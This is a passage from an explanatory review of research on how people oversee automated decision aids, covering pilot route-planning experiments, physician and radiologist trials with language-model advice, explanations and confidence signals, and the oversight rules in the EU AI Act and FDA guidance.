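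The sketching version requires the pilot to propose a route before the computer contributes anything. None of the versions is a full critiquing system, though, because the computer didn't object to a poor route.

| Number of pilots out of 10 | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| First flight: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
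| Third flight: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Third flight: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

On the first flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of those who sketched stayed further from it than the computer's route did. Layton and colleagues attributed this to sketching, which requires a pilot to choose each leg separately. When deciding whether to turn towards the destination, pilots who sketched enlarged the part of the map where the turn passed close to the forecast storm, and several then remarked that the storm might move further than predicted. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it appeared to clear the storm.

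The computer's route was also reasonable, so nobody made an error on the first flight. Sketching led some pilots to a worse route on the second flight, where tailwinds made the northern route better. Four of the ten pilots who sketched went south, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots in this group hadn't looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north.

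The third flight tested how pilots responded to a wrong suggestion. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas, where such storms can grow and merge. Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose this route, compared with one of the ten who sketched. This is weak evidence, because chance would produce a gap this large about three times in ten even if the version made no difference.

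The suggestion evidently narrowed the search on the first flight, but it didn't on the third, where nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction. Several found the better western route but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence over its last third. They went back to the computer's route without examining the storms beside it as closely. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

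Layton and colleagues therefore thought that "overreliance" was too shallow an explanation. These pilots had considered other routes, but they treated the computer's route as the default and kept it as soon as they found one fault with the alternative. Telling a pilot to consider other routes wouldn't correct this, because he needed to apply the same test to the computer's route.

Drawing the route didn't always prevent the error either. One pilot who sketched chose each leg by looking only at the nearest storm and chose the same poor eastern route by himself. Another flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. A critiquing system could have warned the second pilot about his fuel use. It probably couldn't have helped the first if it also treated the forecast as certain, because his route wouldn't have broken any of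 its rules.

As one remedy, Layton and colleagues proposed having the computer show the best route on each side of a storm. The pilot would get efficient routes but no single default, and would have to look at the weather to choose between them. The researchers cautioned that pilots might still fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

### Advice before or after the physician's answer

Later researchers took up the idea as "cognitive forcing", which means changing the interface to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these changes with 199 people: making an initial decision before the advice appeared, waiting for it, or having to request it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. However, people gave the worst ratings to the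 designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants weren't professionals, so the study doesn't show how the designs would work for physicians or pilots.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it mattered if 70 American physicians received a model's advice before or after making their own diagnoses. Each had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 customized for the study. Twenty-seven physicians saw the model's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using ordinary reference works, then pasted the case and their answers into the program. The model produced its own diagnoses and a table comparing them with the physician's, with comments for and against each diagnosis. The physicians could then discuss the case with the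 model before keeping or revising their answers.

This second arrangement resembles a critiquing system, but it presents its own complete diagnosis even when the physician is right, whereas AIDA would not have interrupted a technologist who was right.

Physicians who gave their own diagnosis first scored 75 per cent before they saw any advice and 82 per cent afterwards. Those who saw the model's analysis first scored 85 per cent. The estimated difference between the two orders was 3.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), so the trial doesn't show which order is better overall. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points.

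The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient. On those parts, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). This appears to contradict the blood-bank pilot study, where people did better when they did their own work first.

The accuracy of the advice may explain the difference. The model alone scored 87 per cent, compared with the physicians' 75, so being influenced by it generally helped in this trial. Nobody had planted errors in the advice, so the trial measured how well each order let physicians benefit from a good system and provides little evidence of how well either order protects them from a bad suggestion. The third flight in the pilots' experiment did test this, but with one case and ten pilots per version.

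Asking for the operator's diagnosis first can prevent errors when the system is wrong, but it can also lead operators to reject right suggestions, and a designer has to weigh these effects against each other. Suppose that asking first prevents 30 per cent of wrong suggestions from causing an error, and that the system is right 90 per cent of the time. In 100 cases there are 10 wrong suggestions, so asking first prevents three errors. It does more harm than good if operators who have committed to their own diagnosis reject more than three of the 90 right suggestions that they would otherwise have accepted. If the system is right only 70 per cent of the time, asking first prevents nine errors, so operators could reject up to nine right suggestions before it did more harm than good. The design is therefore easiest to justify where the system is often wrong, or where acting on a wrong suggestion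 does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

### The cost in time

Everett and colleagues measured an average of 688 seconds per case when the physician answered first and 631 when the model went first. The 57-second difference could have been due to chance. Six physicians in the first group hadn't followed the instructions, for instance by pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding these physicians widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant.

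An extra minute and a half is little time to spend on a difficult diagnosis, but it would add half an hour a day for a physician who sees 20 patients. The added time may be greater in ordinary work than in the trial, where every physician had to write out a full answer, including those who saw the model's analysis first. In ordinary work, someone who receives a suggestion can often accept it with one click, and asking for a diagnosis first would remove most of the time saved.

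Some operators don't have time to give their own diagnosis first. A pilot with an engine-fire warning can't write one down before the message appears, and a pilot who has to reroute around a storm needs a workable route quickly. In the flight-planning experiment, some pilots who sketched routes made six attempts before settling on one. Layton and colleagues warned that such difficulties could use up valuable time and attention in an emergency.

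A critiquing system saves some time after the operator has decided, because it comments only when it finds a discrepancy, but it may lose that advantage if its rules are too strict. A technologist who identifies the right antibody by an unusual but sound method could receive several irrelevant objections and would have to read each one to rule it out. As with false alarms, she may then learn to dismiss the comments, including important ones such as the one about the single dose.

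### Whether people defend their first answer

Operators who have written down a diagnosis may look for reasons to keep it. Schemmer and colleagues suspected that this happened in their hotel-review experiment, where participants seldom took advice that would have corrected them. But no participants saw the advice before answering, so distrust of the advice could explain the result equally well.

The physicians in the newer trial changed their minds more readily. Everett and colleagues scored the final diagnosis and next steps out of four points. Physicians had full marks in 61 of the 146 cases before they saw the advice. Their score rose in 52 of the other 85 cases, or 61 per cent, and fell in 12 cases overall. All 14 physicians who didn't discuss anything with the model after reading its analysis still changed some of their answers.

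That doesn't rule out some defensiveness. The group that saw the advice first still did better on the same questions, as one would expect if the others had stuck to part of what they wrote. But another explanation concerns the model.

The model had been told to disregard the physician's answers in its own analysis, but its input included them, and they seem to have influenced it. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases from each group and compared the physician's three diagnoses with the model's supposedly independent list. All three appeared on that list in 48 per cent of the cases where the physician had answered first, and in 3 per cent of the others. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 per cent.

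Physicians who answered first may therefore have received worse advice. A model that repeats a physician's mistake gives false confirmation, as when two displays agree because they read from the same faulty sensor. The physician is likely to find this agreement more convincing than an older critiquing system's lack of objections, because it comes with reasons.

Software can keep the physician's answer from biasing the model by having the model analyse the case before it receives that answer. A separate step can then compare the two. The physician still commits to an answer before seeing the model's advice. If the advantage of seeing the advice first disappeared under this arrangement, the model's bias would have been the likely cause. If the advantage remained, the physicians' attachment to their own answers would be a more likely explanation.

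The timing of the comment probably matters too. In the blood-bank pilot study, the computer critiqued technologists while they worked. A technologist who learns immediately that she shouldn't have crossed off Jka has one mark to undo. If she learns this after she has identified the antibody and written her report, she has a conclusion to defend and more work to repeat. But an operator who expects the system to catch each slip may take less care over each step.

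### Operators who can't form a diagnosis

A critiquing system needs a diagnosis or a plan to criticise. An operator who has no idea what is wrong can only guess. Guessing takes extra time and leaves the operator no better able to judge the system's correction than if the system had proposed it at the start. Some of the engineering students who debugged circuits with a chat assistant were in this position.

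Professionals can have such gaps as well. *Empirical evaluation of the transfusion medicine tutor* (2020) reports that, while developing AIDA, the researchers found that many students and other laboratory staff had serious difficulty identifying antibodies, especially when these were weak or when a patient had more than one. They therefore turned the program into a teaching system.

Teaching and critiquing call for different comments. A technologist who knows about doses but has overlooked one needs only a short reminder that cell 2 has a single dose of the antigen. A beginner needs to learn why the dose matters, then practise on cases with known answers, where a mistake can't harm anyone. Until then, the answers she gives before seeing the system's will mostly be guesses, and a colleague who can identify the antibody should check the result before the transfusion.

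## Explanations, confidence signals and warnings

Most decision-support systems show their suggestion before the operator has formed a diagnosis. Designers often add information beside the suggestion to help the operator judge it. An explanation gives reasons for the suggestion. A confidence signal, such as a percentage or a coloured light, shows an estimate of how likely it is to be right. A warning prompts the operator to check it more carefully.

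In one example, a pump trips its relay a minute or two after every start. The technician measured the motor's current during the starting surge and entered 70 amps, and the system wrongly diagnosed a winding fault. An explanation might list that reading among the reasons for the diagnosis, a confidence signal might show 60 per cent, and a warning might read "Verify before replacing parts." Any of these could help the technician trace the error to the false reading, but only under certain conditions.

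### Reasons that the operator can check

An explanation helps operators detect an error only if it includes something they can check with less effort than solving the case again. For example, a system might base its diagnosis on a current of 70 amps, a normal voltage and a shaft that turns. If the current is actually 11 amps, a technician can discover this by measuring it again, which takes a minute or two, and will then know that the diagnosis relied on a wrong value.

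Suppose the explanation is instead that heat wears out windings and that a worn winding often trips the relay. Both statements are true whether or not this winding is worn, so the technician learns nothing about the pump from them. By Bayes' rule, an explanation that would look equally convincing for a right suggestion and a wrong one should not change his opinion.

Other explanations are relevant but take too much work to check. For example, the system might report that the motor's current waveform resembles those of 400 motors with bad windings. The technician would need an analyser and most of an afternoon to confirm this. He would do better to measure the winding's resistance, which he could have done without the explanation.

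An explanation also may not give the system's real reasons. Image classifiers often come with a heat map, which colours the parts of the picture that contributed most to the answer. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, notes that heat maps may cover broad regions instead of precise structures, and that a small change in the picture can substantially alter related maps. An operator who refutes a stated reason therefore hasn't necessarily refuted the diagnosis, which may have been based on something else.

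### A signal that is lower when the suggestion is wrong

A confidence signal helps operators detect errors only if it tends to be lower for wrong suggestions. Suppose again that a technician reviews 100 suggestions, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. If the system shows "90 per cent" beside each one, the figure is perfectly calibrated, because 90 per cent of the suggestions marked with it are right. But it doesn't help the technician find the 10 wrong ones.

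Suppose a system makes 100 suggestions, 10 of them wrong, and a red light comes on for 7 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. Of the 16 suggestions with a red light, 44 per cent are wrong, compared with fewer than 4 per cent of the other 84. The technician can therefore spend most of his time checking the suggestions with a red light.

He may still catch fewer errors than without the lights, when he rejected 6 of the 10 wrong suggestions. If he checks only the 16 red ones and misses 2 of the 7 errors among them, he catches 5, though with much less work. If he catches all 7 and checks the rest closely enough to find one of the other 3, he catches 8.

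Some errors don't lower the system's confidence score. A system usually calculates this score from the same inputs as its suggestion, so if a sensor falsely reads 70 amps, the system diagnoses a faulty winding with the same confidence as if the reading were true. A useful signal for this kind of error has to come from other evidence, such as a second current sensor.

The system's overall accuracy is the same for every suggestion, so it can't help the operator tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but it can help him correct how readily he accepts them. A technician who thought the system was right 99% of the time has reason to reject suggestions more readily when he learns that the true figure is 90%.

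A warning that appears beside every suggestion doesn't help operators tell which ones are wrong, and the constant "Verify" message in Skitka's flight simulation had no significant effect. A warning is more useful if it appears only in doubtful cases or names what to check. For the pump, the message "Current reading: two seconds after start" would point the technician directly to his mistake.

### A trial of accuracy figures and coloured lights

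In Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's 2025 trial, physicians with AI training scored lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. The same researchers then tested a remedy with 72 such physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each assessed six written cases and could open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained a deliberate, clinically significant error.

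One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the panel, and a numerical rating and a coloured light with each recommendation. To produce the rating, three language models from different families each stated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers took the average. The trial's registration names the models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and gives these rules for the light:

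- **Red:** the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange:** the average is above ChatGPT's usual accuracy but below 100 per cent.
- **Green:** all three models are 100 per cent confident.

Under this plan, a standard safety warning stayed on the screen even beside a green light, to discourage over-reliance.

Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The abstract gives one difference for all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the wrong recommendations and how much from the right ones. Several combinations would fit:

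| Change on the three cases with right recommendations | Change on the three cases with wrong recommendations |
|---|---|
| 4 points lower | 19 points higher |
| None | 15 points higher |
| 4 points higher | 11 points higher |

A red or orange light could plausibly make a physician reject good advice, and a green one could persuade a hesitant physician to accept it. The registered aims included comparing the effect across the colours, which would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

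The trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them caused the effect. In principle, only the case-specific rating and light could help a physician pick out the three wrong recommendations. The accuracy figure may even have been misleading, since half of the recommendations were wrong by design, while the figure was presumably well above 50%, as a model that inaccurate on standard datasets would be unlikely to be in use.

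The lights probably also worked better in the trial than they would in a clinic, because the researchers had planted the errors. A model can easily flag a mistake that it would never have made. But GPT-5.1 may well rate ChatGPT's own mistakes as correct, and models from other companies may agree if they learned from similar texts. Averaging the ratings of three models reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but it doesn't help when all three share the same error.

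Errors are also rarer in ordinary use. Suppose the light turns red for 70 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, 88 per cent of red lights mark wrong recommendations. If only one in 20 is wrong, that share falls to 27 per cent, and physicians may start to ignore the lights.

### Step-by-step reasons and ranked lists in radiology

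A woman of 59 came to an emergency department with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass there, along with growths in her liver and changes in her spine. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread. Researchers asked GPT-4 to diagnose her in three formats:

- **Diagnosis only:** a short answer that correctly named a melanoma of the eye as the likely source.
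- **Step-by-step reasons:** the same diagnosis, with the years of blindness among the reasons, as a sign of long-standing disease in the eye.
- **Ranked list:** five possible diagnoses with brief reasons. The list put another kind of cancer first and left out melanoma altogether.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 20 real cases of this kind to each of 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. They randomly assigned each radiologist to one of the three formats or to a group without a model, and left the model's errors in place.

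Radiologists who saw a model's step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without a model (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gain was 5.0 points for those who saw only the diagnosis and 2.5 points for those who saw a ranked list, and either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the ranked list, it counts only the model's first choice. Spitzer and colleagues reported most of these rates separately for sound and faulty explanations, so the table gives those as ranges. The last column applies the earlier sensitivity formula to the rates.

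| Format | Model right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Ranked list | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | −0.2 to 0.8 |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 1.8 to 2.1 |

Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasons help physicians find and correct the model's errors. Their results support this in comparison with the ranked list, but not with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists followed about as many wrong diagnoses with the reasons as without them.

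Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasons beat those who saw only its diagnosis by 7.2 percentage points (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Part of this advantage came from more accurate diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised the number it got right from 15 to 16 of the 20 cases, and that one extra case could account for up to 5 points of the difference.

The researchers tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasons. When they kept only the cases where the model did equally well or badly in all formats, step-by-step reasons had no significant advantage. In those cases, radiologists were right 94 per cent of the time with the reasons, 96 per cent with the ranked list and about 90 per cent with the diagnosis only. The second analysis excluded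 the cases where the model's help could differ most between formats, so it may hide a real benefit.

When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, the radiologists followed it 94 per cent of the time with a faulty explanation and 91 per cent with a sound one. A faulty explanation should have made them hesitate if they were using the reasons as a check, but many of them may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves. The fault can also be small, as in the answer about the woman's eye. One of its reasons is headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case description contains no laboratory result and says only that doctors removed the eye partly to obtain tissue. A radiologist could find that mistake in seconds, but it does not make the diagnosis wrong.

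The ranked list did badly because its first choice was wrong more often and because radiologists followed a wrong first choice at least twice as often as a wrong diagnosis that stood alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians choose from it and stop looking for other diagnoses. A radiologist who did that in the woman's case could not have reached the right answer. But the model erred on different cases in each format, and some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so the format may not explain all of the difference in how often radiologists followed the model's errors.

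### Written reasons for a skin diagnosis

The radiology experiment compared whole answers, so the diagnosis could change along with the explanation. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied only the explanation. One program classified a skin image, and participants then saw its answer with only a confidence figure, with a heat map, with similar images, or with reasons written by a version of GPT-4 that can read images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and Columbia DBMI described it in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

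In the first of two experiments, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were melanomas or harmless. Each participant judged 12 images, once with a program's answer and once without it. The program was wrong about two of the images. Overall, participants were right 69.7 per cent of the time without the program and 75.8 per cent with it. The table shows how much each form of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

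| Help from the program | Program right | Program wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Both effects were about 50 per cent larger when the program gave written reasons than when it gave only an answer. People followed the program more often when it was right, but also when it was wrong, so the reasons made them more willing to accept its answers without making them better at judging them. Reasons produced the best overall result only because the program was usually right. On these figures, people given reasons would do worse than people given only the answer if the program were right less than about 58 per cent of the time.

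The reasons misled people in the case of one harmless mole, which the program classified as a melanoma. GPT-4 wrote reasons to support that answer, including that the mole's two halves didn't match. Anyone can see some irregularity in the picture, but seeing it is only useful to someone who knows that harmless moles can be irregular too. A reason that is easy to confirm can therefore strengthen a wrong belief if the operator doesn't know how often it is also true of other conditions.

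GPT-4 was explaining answers that the other program had already given, so it wrote justifications for the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Xu and colleagues add that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. Zewe reports in an MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing. Vague explanations are hard to refute because they fit almost any mole.

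### Physicians with the same kinds of help

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin images. The task was much harder, and without help their first choice was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. Help from a program raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, and its wrong answers hardly lowered their accuracy, whatever form the help took.

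The physicians' accuracy improved least with written reasons, rising by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points when they saw only the answer and its confidence figure. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The preprint's interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with reasons to 4.4 points better.

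Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to wrong advice. Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the AI's text to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. A physician who is right about one image in nine can't become much less accurate, and replacing a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis doesn't change the physician's score.

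The physicians also failed to use much of the program's correct advice. The program was right about roughly 79 per cent of the images, but even with its help, the physicians' first choice was right only about a third of the time. People who seldom put the program's answer first will rarely be misled by it, even if they cannot tell when it is wrong.

A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task supports the researchers' view somewhat better. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they never gave a right answer when the program was wrong. But this measure is also flawed because each participant saw only two or three wrong answers from the program. Someone who knew too little to diagnose those images alone would count as deferential even without following the program. This may partly explain why deferential participants started with lower accuracy.

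The written reasons did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without the program and 0.49 with written reasons, and the benefit held even when the program was wrong. A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can send those patients to a specialist. In laypeople, however, written reasons weakened the connection between confidence and accuracy when the program was wrong.

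The protection that experience gave also seemed to depend on whether physicians made their own diagnosis before seeing the program's answer. The share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the answer, with written reasons, first.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

In one experiment, radiologists did better when they were given reasons with a diagnosis than when they were given the diagnosis alone. In the other, adding reasons may have made primary care physicians do worse. The results may conflict less than they seem to, because a true benefit of 2 or 3 points would fit both. The radiologists' result is compatible with a benefit of 0.3 to 14.2 points, and the physicians' result with a benefit of up to 4.4 points.

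If the effects do differ, a likely cause is that the two groups had different information. The radiologists had a written history, and the model's reasons referred to facts in it, such as the years of blindness, so they could quickly check the reasons against the history. The primary care physicians had one photograph and no history. A sentence about the colour or edge of a rash gave them a feature to look for, but judging what it meant required knowledge of skin disease that most of them lacked.

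Explanations can help dermatologists diagnose melanoma more accurately. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared the decisions 76 dermatologists made when they saw only a program's prediction with those they made when they also saw explanations. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, was 79.9 per cent with the prediction alone and 82.7 per cent with the explanations. The gain was statistically significant but uneven. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse, and 22 stayed the same.

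Neither the radiology experiment nor the skin experiment found that written reasons made experts better at rejecting a wrong suggestion than a diagnosis alone did. The reasons came from the model that had made the error or from one generating arguments for it, so they rarely contained anything that would expose the mistake. In the trial with coloured lights, the researchers had planted the errors, so the three models that rated the recommendations were not rating their own mistakes. This may explain why the lights helped, but the trials measured different things and no experiment has directly compared lights with written reasons.

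### What clinicians ask for

Designers often decide what a system should display by asking its users. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces about systems they had used for at least three months. Six were clinicians, including two radiologists, and they still made the final decision themselves.

The clinicians wanted to know when the system might be unreliable, which features had shaped its recommendation and which alternatives it had evaluated. One radiologist wanted a warning when a scan's slice thickness or angle could make a bleed harder to find, or when the scan differed from the training data. Several participants preferred an explanation of why the system had rejected other outcomes to a single top recommendation. The bank employees in the study wanted reasons they could give customers, but such explanations may not help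 anyone find an error.

The message the radiologist requested meets the condition for a useful explanation. He can check a scan's slice thickness much faster than he can search the scan again, and if thick slices do cause the program to miss bleeds, the message will appear more often when the program is wrong. The experiments with radiologists and skin images did not test this kind of message.

The clinicians' request for alternatives fits the measurements less well, because the radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed a wrong first choice more often than any other group. The clinicians may have wanted something else, such as the strongest evidence against the recommendation, which a ranked list doesn't necessarily include. But a designer who took their request literally could have built a ranked list, the format that performed worst.

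Experienced clinicians also wanted short signals that could quickly support or challenge their judgement, but thought trainees needed fuller reasons to learn from. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend matching the explanation to the user's expertise. The skin experiment weakly supports this for experts, since physicians did best with the bare answer, though that result could be due to chance. Fuller reasons may teach trainees how to think through a case, but the medical students in that experiment relied on the program more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Long explanations are safer in training cases with known answers, where a teacher can show which reasons were bad.

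Operators' opinions of a display are a poor substitute for testing it. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, although one led them to follow wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as the others. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations significantly raised dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and trust in the system. Greater trust helps only if the system deserves it, and operators can become more confident in a wrong diagnosis as easily as in a right one. A hospital that wants to try the slice-thickness message could show radiologists scans with known diagnoses, some with the message and some without, and count how many right and wrong suggestions they reject in each case.

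## Authority, time and records: what oversight requires in practice

A radiologist who doubts an automated suggestion can protect the patient only if the hospital gives her enough time to check it and permission to reject it. If she is right, someone also has to record the correction, or the system may repeat the mistake with the next patient.

### Answering for a decision without controlling it

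Woods described a "responsibility/authority double-bind" for operators whose only practical options are to accept or reject a machine's suggestions. They are responsible for the outcome, but the machine makes the diagnosis. Woods thought operators could respond in two ways. Some would reject every suggestion, perhaps by finding or inventing grounds for calling the machine unreliable. Others would stop judging the suggestions and never override the machine, because the consequences for them of a mistaken override would be too severe.

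People usually avoid this conflict when they consult each other. A physician who refers a patient to a specialist generally hands over both authority and responsibility for the problem, but one who consults a diagnostic system keeps the responsibility even though the system does much of the work.

Woods cited reports of the same conflict with simpler decision aids and with automated plant control, but gave no figures. A short calculation shows how penalties could produce both outcomes. Let *p* be the probability, in the operator's judgement, that the suggestion is wrong. Overriding it is in his own interest if:

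*p* × his cost for accepting a wrong suggestion > (1 − *p*) × his cost for rejecting a right one

If overriding a correct suggestion and following a wrong one are equally bad for the operator, he should override whenever he thinks the suggestion is more likely wrong than right. But his managers may reprimand him for a mistaken override and say little when he follows bad advice from the approved system. If a mistaken override is nine times as bad for him, he needs to be 90 per cent sure the suggestion is wrong before he overrides it.

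The next table applies this rule to the technician who reviewed 100 suggestions about pumps, 10 of them wrong. His sensitivity stays at 1.5 in every row.

| Which mistake costs him more | How sure he must be that the suggestion is wrong | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 10) | Right suggestions rejected (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong suggestion, 99 times as much | 1% | 9.9 | 71 |
| Accepting a wrong suggestion, 4 times as much | 20% | 6 | 9 |
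| Neither | 50% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Rejecting a right suggestion, 9 times as much | 90% | 0.2 | 0 |

In the last row, the technician accepts about 98 per cent of the wrong suggestions. He is responding sensibly to the penalties, which wouldn't change if an auditor diagnosed automation bias and sent him on a course. In the first row, he rejects about 81 of the 100 suggestions, so the plant gets little use from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time.

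A plant can't drop all penalties, because careless overrides do damage. It can judge an override by the evidence operators had at the time, and apply the same test when they follow bad advice. It can also give them options besides accepting or rejecting the advice, such as postponing the repair until they have taken another measurement. Woods thought operators should treat a machine's output as evidence for their own decision, not as a finished solution to approve or veto.

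### The European rules

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the main provision. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
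- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Operators must be allowed to use the button they are given, so the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This addresses part of Woods's conflict, but neither article covers how an employer may treat someone whose override turns out to be wrong. Arguably, a technician who expects a reprimand lacks real authority, and a court may eventually have to decide whether this is so.

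The duty concerning automation bias is weaker, because awareness of a bias doesn't remove it. Skitka's students kept following wrong instructions even after a lesson on commission errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can put a notice on the screen but can't control how many other patients the nurse is watching.

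The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The second check helps only if it is partly independent of the first. If both reviewers compare the same blurred photograph, they may make the same mistake. Adding a second crew member made no significant difference in Skitka's simulation.

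None of these high-risk rules applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure and employment. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** for AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers.

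The law firm Reed Smith's summary, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, lists medical devices under the second date. The amendment also removed AI in products covered by the EU's machinery regulation from the high-risk rules, so a diagnostic aid built into a factory machine may never have to meet Article 14.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

American law relies instead on the condition that professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation. Software that fails this condition is still legal, but the FDA oversees it as a medical device. The agency explained how it interprets this condition in nonbinding guidance on 29 January 2026.

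The FDA recommends that developers state who their software is for, which patients it covers and which inputs it needs, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's document by the consultancy Innolitics. Developers should also describe in plain language how the software reaches a recommendation, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag any input that is missing, corrupted or unexpected.

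The agency recommends this even for proprietary software. Woods had met commercial developers in the 1980s who were reluctant to show the rules behind a diagnosis, because competitors might use a series of such explanations to help copy the product. Some also feared that a user who learned too much from them would leave and set up a rival business.

This information could help a physician catch several kinds of error. She can learn from a note that the potassium value is missing from the inputs. A description of the clinical studies may show that her patient is much older than anyone in them. If the software shows how it matched her patient to a guideline, she can notice a step that doesn't follow.

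Reviewing the basis of a recommendation isn't an independent check. Suppose the laboratory has swapped two patients' blood samples. Every value on the screen supports the recommendation, and the physician can follow all the reasoning without finding anything wrong. To discover the swap, she needs a new sample or a symptom that doesn't fit the results.

She also needs time. Reviewing 60 recommendations a day for two minutes each would take her two hours. The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the condition, because a professional is unlikely to have time for the review. For example, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules on suitable software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same software as a device if the software predicted an event within the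 next 24 hours. Covington points out that the agency hasn't defined which decisions are "time critical", so developers have to guess about cases in between.

Language models do not fit the condition well. A developer can describe a model's training and test results, but the reasons the model gives for its answer about a particular patient may not be what produced that answer. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address, although the agency includes AI and machine learning among the methods that a developer should summarise.

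### Green's objection and a reply

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argues that policies requiring human oversight create a false sense of security. Lawmakers permit risky systems on the understanding that somebody will catch the mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. According to Green, the policies make faulty systems easier to approve and let developers and the agencies that buy the systems shift blame to the person assigned to oversee them.

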